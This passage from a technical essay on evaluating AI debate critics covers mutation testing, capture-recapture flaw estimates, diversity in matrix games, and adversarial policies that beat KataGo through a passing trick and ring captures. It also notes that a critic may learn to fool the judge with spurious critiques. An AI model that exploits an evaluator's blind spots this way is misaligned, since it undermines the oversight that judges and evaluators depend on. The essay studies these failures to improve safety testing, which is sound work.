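For 73% of the real faults, at least one test that exposed the fault also detected a new mutant. Just and colleagues examined the other 95 faults by hand. They judged that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of them, but saw no obvious way to imitate the remaining 63, about one in six of all the faults. Most of those 63 came from a wrong algorithm. In a subtler case, the program checked whether either of two whole numbers was zero by multiplying them and checking whether the product was zero. With large enough numbers, the product can overflow to zero even though neither number is zero. Someone planting flaws by making small changes to correct code is unlikely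 to produce a mistake like this.

In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad later used a stricter standard. They generated 32,002 mutants by changing the same lines that developers had changed to fix 144 real faults. A mutant counted as strongly coupled to a fault only if it made exactly the same tests fail as the fault did, for the same reasons. About 10% of the mutants met this standard, and about half of the faults had at least one such mutant. This doesn't contradict the 73%, because Just and colleagues required only that a test exposing the fault also detect some new mutant.

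### How a weak correlation can hide a useful score

Just and colleagues found that the mutation score usually correlated moderately or strongly with the detection of real faults, but they did not control for the number of tests. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) controlled for this in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, using real faults from Java and C programs. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when test suites varied in size, but fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when size was held fixed.

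Yet when Papadakis and colleagues ranked suites of equal size by mutation score, the top tenth found more real faults than suites in general. The chance of catching a fault was 11 percentage points higher on average for the Java faults and 46 points higher for the C faults. These averages overstate the overall benefit because they exclude the 40% of Java faults and 13% of C faults for which there was no statistically significant improvement.

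A small invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a program has 100 mutants, and only one of them behaves like the real fault, so that tests catch the fault exactly when they detect that mutant. Suites of a certain size detect 70 mutants on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and every mutant is equally easy to detect. A suite with a score of 70% then has a 70% chance of catching the fault, and one with a score of 80% has an 80% chance. The correlation between the score and catching the fault is

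$$r = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}} \approx 0.11$$

This is weak because 99 of the 100 mutants are unrelated to the fault. But the top tenth of suites detect about 79 mutants on average, so they detect the fault about 9 percentage points more often than a typical suite. The real data look similar. Papadakis and colleagues found that only about 1% of mutants behaved much like the fault under study, although most faults had at least one close match.

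There is also a statistical reason for the low correlations. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, point out that a correlation between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1. If a share $p$ of the suites catch the fault and the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

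$$r_{\max} = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The ceiling is about 0.80 when half the suites catch the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. For one fault in the Java data, 23 of the 6,068 available tests catch it. A random tenth of the tests misses all 23 only about 9% of the time ($0.9^{23}$), so nearly every suite of that size succeeds. Even a perfect score would then have a correlation of only 0.56.

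Chen and colleagues argue that several earlier conclusions about test suite size are therefore unreliable. They also object that developers don't write tests by drawing them at random until they reach a fixed number. The ceiling doesn't explain the results of Inozemtseva and Holmes, because their measure of effectiveness wasn't yes-or-no. The objection to random selection, however, applies to their study.

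Chen and colleagues took a more direct approach, building suites by repeatedly adding a test that increased coverage, or one that detected a new mutant. They compared these with random suites of the same size. On 231 real faults, both methods beat random selection. Until coverage was complete, choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants. After that, choosing by mutants still helped, and the best method was to use coverage first and then mutants.

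So a coarse measure can stop being useful as a search progresses. For critics, this suggests checking whether their critiques cover every part of an answer and, once they do, testing whether the critics find planted flaws. Nobody seems to have tested this order on critics.

### Comparing equal numbers of critiques

Critics can similarly be compared on equal numbers of critiques, since coverage and recall can only rise with more attempts. For example, an evaluator could sample 50 new critiques from an early version of a critic and 50 from a later one, on the same false answers.

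The objection that real tests aren't random draws matters less here, because researchers do draw critiques at random from a model. The ceiling on correlations still matters, so if almost every set of 50 critiques contains the decisive flaw, an evaluator will learn more by comparing sets of five.

Equal numbers of tests or critiques don't guarantee equal effort, though, because a programmer can put ten checks into one test and a critic can put ten objections into one critique. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring test effort directly, for example by running time. The equivalent for critics would be to fix the total amount of text the model generates, including its private reasoning.

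### Estimating the total from overlap

The real faults in these studies are all ones that somebody eventually found. Mutants raise a similar problem. Some behave just like the original program, so no test could detect them, and no general procedure can identify all of these. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore assumed that any mutant the developers' full test suite missed was one of them. The suite missed 35% of the mutants for Apache POI, and some of those may have been faults that the tests failed to catch.

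To estimate how many animals they haven't seen, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) explains how to apply this method to people looking for defects in a document.

Suppose an answer has $N$ flaws. One critic finds $n_1$ of them, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ flaws appear on both lists. If the critics search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the first critic should have found about the same share of the second critic's flaws as of all the flaws:

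$$\frac{m}{n_2} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one critic finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. Together they have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. If they had only five in common, the estimate would be 60. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

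Planted flaws can take the place of one critic. If a critic finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 natural ones, the same reasoning gives $12/0.8 = 15$ natural flaws in total. This works only if planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find. Briand and colleagues cite a textbook's warning that planted software faults are much easier to find, which would make the estimate too low. But Papadakis and colleagues cite a study in which faults planted by hand were much harder to detect than real ones, which would make it too high.

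### Good-Turing and Chao1

Evaluators will often have many critiques from one critic instead of two separate lists. They can group these critiques by alleged flaw, then count the groups with exactly one critique ($f_1$) and those with exactly two ($f_2$).

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses these counts to estimate the chance that the next critique will fall into a new cluster. For $n$ critiques, it is

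$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

We can see why by removing each critique in turn and checking whether any other makes the same objection. The removed critique would have been new only if it was alone in its cluster, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ critiques.

The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the number of clusters, including those not yet seen. If the critiques fall into $S_{\text{obs}}$ clusters, it is

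$$\hat S = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

The bound comes from a standard inequality. Let $\lambda_k$ be the number of times objection $k$ should appear in a sample of this size, and assume that the actual counts follow Poisson distributions, the usual model for counts of rare events. If $f_0$ is the number of objections that never appear, then

$$E[f_0] = \sum_k e^{-\lambda_k}, \qquad E[f_1] = \sum_k \lambda_k e^{-\lambda_k}, \qquad 2E[f_2] = \sum_k \lambda_k^2 e^{-\lambda_k}$$

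The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $E[f_1]^2 \le 2E[f_0]E[f_2]$, so the expected number of unseen objections is at least $E[f_1]^2 / (2E[f_2])$. The bound holds for expected values, so an estimate from a single sample can still be too high.

For example, suppose 20 critiques of an answer form eight clusters, of sizes 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Four clusters contain one critique each, and two contain two each. The chance that the next critique makes a new objection is about 4/20, or 20%, and the estimated total is at least $8 + 16/4 = 12$ kinds of objection.

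A single grouping error can change that number a lot. If the evaluator mistakenly splits one of the pairs into two objections, there are nine clusters, six with one critique and one with two, and Chao1 gives $9 + 36/2 = 27$. Human annotators often disagree about which arguments are the same, so this kind of error is easy to make.

The formulas also count false objections. Suppose someone checks the 20 critiques and finds that the four objections raised only once are all wrong. The remaining 16 critiques form four clusters, each with at least two critiques, so both formulas now suggest that the critic has nothing left to find. An evaluator should therefore verify critiques before estimating the number of flaws.

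The critics in the median example show another limit. Critic A made one real objection six times, and Critic C made three real objections twice each. Neither made any objection exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero for both. This is right for Critic C, which found all three decisive flaws. Critic A's next critique may be about sorting again, as the estimate predicts, but Critic A never found the function's other two flaws.

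### How accurate the estimates were in software inspections

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture estimates on requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected. One document, for a cash machine, contained 29 known defects, and another, for a parking garage, contained 27. These defects were mistakes made in writing the documents, not ones the researchers had planted. Two more documents came from real NASA projects, where the defects were found later in development.

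The researchers applied several formulas to every possible group of inspectors and compared the estimates with the known totals. The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the formulas was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, the best formula had a median error of more than 27%. With four or more, the recommended kind of model, which allows for some defects being easier to find than others, had a median error of between 5% and 16%.

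They recommended a version called the jackknife for four inspectors. Its simplest form takes the number of defects found and adds three-quarters of the number that only one inspector found. Estimators that Chao developed for capture-recapture, related to Chao1, were often closer to the real total, but a few of their estimates were more than three times that total. One of them also failed about 5% of the time with five inspectors, because no defect had been found by exactly two inspectors.

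Other researchers found the same tendency to underestimate. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) attributes it to assumptions that software inspections don't fully satisfy. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) reports that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field still needed experience using such estimates in practice.

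These results are fairly encouraging for groups of four or more people. But the known totals may be too low, since they leave out any defect that nobody noticed. The inspectors also differed in experience, and four critiques from one model are unlikely to be as varied as the work of four people.

### When critics share a blind spot

Critics trained from the same model tend to find the same flaws easy or hard to detect. This increases the overlap between the flaws they report, which makes the estimated total number of flaws too low.

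Suppose an answer has 40 flaws. Each of two critics has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. Each critic finds 20 flaws on average. They should have $20 \times 0.81 + 20 \times 0.01 = 16.4$ in common, so the estimate is about

$$\hat N = \frac{20 \times 20}{16.4} \approx 24$$

The answer has 40 flaws, so the estimate is 16 too low. This happens even if the critics sample their critiques independently, because the same flaws are hard for both. If the flaws that were easy for one critic were hard for the other, the expected overlap would be only 3.6 flaws and the estimate would be about 111. The formula therefore works only if the critics' strengths are unrelated, which is unlikely for two copies of one model.

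Models from different companies can share blind spots too, as the five models did in the public debates.

A flaw that no critic can find is even worse, because it does not affect the counts. Fewster (2015) explains that researchers estimate how many animals they never saw from how often they missed the ones they did see. That works for an animal that is hard to catch, but not for one that never enters a trap. If the answer in the last example had another 100 flaws that neither critic could find, the two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 24. Such flaws would not change the Good-Turing or Chao1 estimates either. Chao1 would still be a valid lower bound, but it could be far below the true number.

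Collecting more critiques from the same model doesn't solve this. The Good-Turing estimate will fall towards zero as the critic runs out of new objections, even if the answer still has flaws.

These estimates are therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If they suggest that many verified flaws remain, the critic probably needs to search further. Even if they suggest that none remain, evaluators still need a different kind of search, such as one by a human expert or a critic with different training. A single new decisive flaw found this way would show that the estimate was wrong.

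Evaluators could also test the estimates on answers with planted flaws. Suppose an answer has 12 planted flaws and the critics find seven of them, each at least three times. The search would look complete by both formulas, even though the critics had missed five flaws. The evaluator could correct later estimates by the same proportion, but *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried a similar correction, using errors from past inspections, and found theoretical limits that the data confirmed. A correction for critics would probably be even less stable, because both the critic and the flaws it faces change during training.

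## Board and matrix games: diverse strategies that stay beatable

Evaluators may never learn that a proof has a flaw if no critic can find it. In a small game, they can learn whether a strategy has a weakness, because a computer can check every possible reply and find the best one. Researchers have used such games to test whether making a set of strategies more diverse also makes it harder to beat.

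### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could gain against a strategy, compared with perfect play. For a pair of strategies $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$ in a two-player zero-sum game, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, define it as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1,2}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\Big]$$

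where $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other player's strategy. Each bracket is one player's shortfall, the quantity that an exploration guarantee would have to bound for a critic.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who knows only rock and paper, and plays rock with probability $p$, averages $-p$ against paper and $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ against scissors. The two averages are equal when $p = 1/3$, so this player can guarantee no better than an average loss of 1/3 per game. Perfect play breaks even, so the player is exploitable by 1/3.

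Learning a hundred more strategies that mix rock and paper in different proportions would not reduce the loss, because the player could already mix them. Adding a strategy that plays rock 99% of the time and scissors 1% would reduce the loss only from 0.333 to 0.330. Adding pure scissors would bring it to zero.

A player who has met only rock and paper cannot know that scissors is missing, because paper never loses to either. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that a strategy which looks worse than another may be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. They compare this to the exploration problem in reinforcement learning.

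### What strategies do and whom they beat

Two strategies can differ in what they do or in how well they do against various opponents. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) calls these behavioural diversity and response diversity. For example, the two critiques of the random-walk formula had similar behaviour but very different responses, because only one of them convinced the judge that the solution was wrong. Self-BLEU and embedding spread measure only behavioural diversity.

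Most work on diversity in games builds on a method called policy-space response oracles. Each player keeps a population of strategies, and the algorithm finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. It then trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against the opponent's equilibrium mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. Researchers have tried to improve this method by also rewarding the new strategy for being different from those already in the population.

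Balduzzi and colleagues measure response. They want to ignore differences in behaviour that make no difference to results, as well as "agents that lose in new and surprising ways". Their effective diversity is

$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max(\phi_{ij}, 0)$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is strategy $i$'s payoff against strategy $j$ and $p_i$ is the weight of strategy $i$ in the population's equilibrium. With rock and paper, all the weight goes on paper, so $d = 0$. With rock, paper and scissors, each has a weight of 1/3 and there are three winning match-ups, so $d = 3 \times 1/9 = 1/3$.

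Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, also measure response, despite their title. They imagine drawing a random subset of the population in a way that favours strategies with dissimilar results, and take the expected size of that subset:

$$\text{expected cardinality} = \text{Tr}\big(I - (MM^\top + I)^{-1}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the table of payoffs and $I$ is the identity matrix. Perez Nieves and colleagues prefer this measure to counting independent rows of the table, because a near-copy of an existing strategy can raise that count by one.

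They also discuss a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, X, that beats each of the other three by 2/5. The table gives both measures for several populations.

| Population | Guaranteed loss, ordinary game | Guaranteed loss, game with X | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper | 1/3 | 2/5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rock, paper and an exact copy of rock | 1/3 | 2/5 | 0 | 1.33 |
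| Rock, paper, scissors | 0 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1.50 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, X | not applicable | 0 | 0 | 2.15 |

When the population gains X, the one strategy that makes it unbeatable, the equilibrium puts all its weight on X, so effective diversity falls to zero. X is like a debate critic that immediately points out the fatal flaw. Expected cardinality rises when the population gains X, but also when it gains a useless copy of rock.

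Training for effective diversity can even prevent an algorithm from finding X. Balduzzi and colleagues' method for this trains each strategy only against those it beats or ties. Rock therefore trains against rock and scissors, where it already scores a total of 1 and X would score only 0.8. The same holds for paper and scissors, so the algorithm stops with a population that X beats every time.

Liu and colleagues reward both kinds of diversity. Their behavioural bonus depends on how differently the new strategy acts in the situations it reaches, and their response bonus depends on how far its results lie from any mixture of existing results. They tested the bonuses on a game where each strategy is a point on a plane and a good player has to spread its choices over several peaks. Exploitability was 0.132 without a bonus, 0.138 with the response bonus, 0.411 with the behavioural bonus and 0.133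 with both.

The behavioural bonus seems to have harmed the final mixture more than the population itself. Liu and colleagues also calculated the score each population could guarantee with the best mix of its strategies. Against the strongest opponents they tried, this score was −0.125 without a bonus, −0.126 with the behavioural bonus and −0.122 with both bonuses. So the population trained for varied behaviour contained strategies about as good as the others', but the algorithm combined them badly. Similarly, a critic may be able to produce a decisive refutation but usually say something else.

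### Why more diversity need not help

Yao and colleagues criticize the earlier response measures for rewarding a population when it enlarges its gamescape, the set of results it can get against known opponents by mixing its strategies. Two strategies can get the same results against every known opponent but different results against an unknown one. A strategy can also enlarge the gamescape by losing in an unusual way.

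Their counterexample gives one player stronger versions of rock, paper and scissors, each of which also beats its ordinary version. The player already has ordinary scissors, strong rock and strong paper. So far the opponent has played only rock, paper and an even mix of the two, so the player doesn't yet know the results in the last column.

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
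|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scissors (in the population) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong rock (in the population) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper (in the population) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half strong rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Strong scissors has the same record as ordinary scissors against rock and paper, so it adds nothing to the gamescape. The half-and-half strategy does worse against rock than strong rock does, but its record is new, so it scores higher on a gamescape measure. Yet adding the half-and-half strategy leaves the amount the population can guarantee per game at 1/5, while adding strong scissors raises it to 1/3. Yao and colleagues conclude that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower exploitability.

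Measuring a critic's variety by which answers it defeats can miss differences between its strategies. Two ways of attacking a proof might look redundant because they win against the same answers in the training set, even though only one of them would expose a false answer that the proposer has not tried yet.

Yao and colleagues instead compare the strategies themselves. They define the policy hull as every mixture of the strategies in a population, and reward a new strategy for its distance from the nearest mixture:

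$$\pi^{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{u(\pi, \sigma) + \lambda \min_{\pi' \in H} \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s))\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the opponent's current mixture, $H$ is the policy hull and $\lambda$ is the weight on diversity. KL, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is averaged over the situations $s$ that the new strategy reaches.

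They prove that a population whose hull contains another's is no more exploitable than the other, provided that each population's exploitability is that of the best mixture it can form. This exploitability is zero exactly when the hull contains an equilibrium of the full game. They also prove that if each step finds the true optimum, the process can stop only once it has found such an equilibrium. The gamescape measures have no comparable guarantee.

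Enlarging the hull can also leave exploitability unchanged. The half-and-half strategy lies outside the old hull because it sometimes plays ordinary rock, so adding it enlarges the hull, but the guarantee stays at 1/5. Only strategies that answer the opponent's best replies reduce exploitability, and a distance measure doesn't identify them.

The method reduced exploitability more than competing methods did in Leduc poker, a simplified poker game, and in a matrix game built from a table of results among 888 StarCraft II strategies. Exploitability took too much computation to measure in the larger version of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, so the researchers played the trained strategies against one another. The method's strategies won 58% to 64% of games against those from three other methods. This is weaker evidence, because a strategy can beat three rivals and still lose to an opponent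 nobody has trained. The best value of $\lambda$ also differed from game to game, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing it.

The policy hull would be a poor measure of how widely a critic has searched. Each word a critic writes is an action, so a critic that learned to reword its only objection would move well outside its old hull without finding a new one. A behavioural measure can work in rock-paper-scissors partly because moves there can't be paraphrased.

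### The weakness that KataGo's self-play missed

Go is far too large to compute exploitability, but researchers can train an opponent to look for a winning reply. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human player.

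Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a new network to beat it. The network could query KataGo's move in any position but had no access to its weights. It started from random weights, partly to encourage exploration, and at first it would have lost almost every game to the full program. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

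The first successful opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the opponent lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the training against this protected version and found a much more serious weakness. The new opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, already well beyond human strength, and 72% when it examined 10 million. The opponent was otherwise bad at Go and lost to amateurs.

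Training the attacking program took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

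KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions containing such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its success after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. One alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat an opponent and training the opponent to beat KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer.

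| Version attacked | Opponent | Opponent's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repair | Ring attack | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023, more such training | New ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024, also trained on the two attacks above | Larger ring attack | 56% | 65,536 |
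| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last opponent in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

More search usually helped KataGo resist attacks. *Beyond the Board*, the research group FAR.AI's account of the work, reports that the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. The "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, also worked less well against deeper search. The earlier repair had not prepared KataGo for the gift attack because this attack did not involve rings.

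Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a player that meets only copies of itself may have little incentive to explore. The vision transformer result rules out the original type of network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying population methods like those in the matrix games, but nobody has shown that more varied training opponents would have prevented the weakness.

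The ring attacks also raise a problem for cluster coverage. A Go player would group them together because they differ only in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and people find them about equally easy to defend against. Yet KataGo could learn to beat one and still lose to the next. Someone who counted kinds of attack would have marked rings as covered after the first repair. An evaluator might similarly mark "unjustified step" as covered when a critic can detect only some unjustified steps.

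### Training a fresh critic as a test

An opponent trained against a frozen player gives a lower bound on exploitability, as Wang and colleagues note, because the best possible opponent must do at least as well. The same reasoning applies to a critic's shortfall. If $V$ is again expected reward and the proposer is frozen, a newly trained critic with policy $\pi_{\text{fresh}}$ gives the bound

$$\text{shortfall}(\pi) \ge V(\pi_{\text{fresh}}) - V(\pi)$$

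If the old critic wins 20% of the judge's votes and the fresh critic wins 55%, the old critic's shortfall is at least 35 percentage points. This calculation requires no embedding model, cluster definitions or planted flaws.

Buhl and colleagues' proposal to freeze the proposer and continue training the critic is a version of this test. The KataGo experiments suggest that evaluators should instead train a new critic from a different starting point, since more self-play had not exposed KataGo's weakness. The critic can't start from random weights, because it needs prior training in language and the subject, but it could start from a different company's model or from a checkpoint before debate training. Evaluators could also increase the difficulty gradually, as the KataGo experiments did, by training the new critic against early versions of the proposer before the final one.

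A large gain in reward would not by itself show that the old critic had missed refutations, because the fresh critic may only be better at fooling the judge. Even in Go, where the rules determine who has won, the first winning opponent used a trick with passing and scoring. Evaluators should expect similar tricks in debate, such as spurious critiques, and may have to block them and retrain the critic, as Wang and colleagues did with their Go opponent.

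Counting verified refutations would therefore be better. Suppose both critics make the same number of attempts on 200 answers, and experts confirm that the fresh critic found a decisive flaw in 30 answers where the old critic found none. Those 30 are direct evidence of what the old critic missed in that sample. It may have missed some by chance, so evaluators should give it many more attempts at those answers before concluding that it could not find the flaws.

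A failed search is much harder to interpret than a successful one. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the opponents did fairly badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look robust. The last opponent beat all three versions, even when KataGo searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training.

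Separate searches against the final version also gave very different results. Tseng and colleagues trained another opponent from an early checkpoint, without using any intermediate versions of KataGo. This opponent won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help. That search alone would have made KataGo look nearly safe at 4,096 positions, although the last opponent in the series won 42% of games at 65,536.

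Evaluators should therefore run several searches from different starting points and report how much computing power each one used. Tseng and colleagues treat the computing power needed for a successful attack as a measure of robustness. The opponent that won 42% of games used about 26% as much computing power as the KataGo version it attacked, and the one that won 81% used less than 5%. If a fresh critic finds many new refutations with only 5% of the computing power used in the original training, that training searched badly, but if it finds none, a larger search might still succeed.

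This test could take a lot of computing power. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. Searching for attacks in debate may take less computing power in some subjects, because a critic starts training with extensive knowledge of mathematics or programming. However, its possible replies are open-ended text instead of a limited set of legal moves.

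The matrix games also differ from debate in their timing. Players in rock-paper-scissors choose at the same time, so they need to mix their strategies to stay unpredictable, whereas a critic sees the answer before it replies. A player who knew only rock and paper but saw the opponent's choice first could always avoid losing, but still could not beat paper. Similarly, a critic needs a winning reply to each false answer the proposer might give, including answers that have not yet come up in training, but it does not need to spread its attempts evenly over many kinds of objection.
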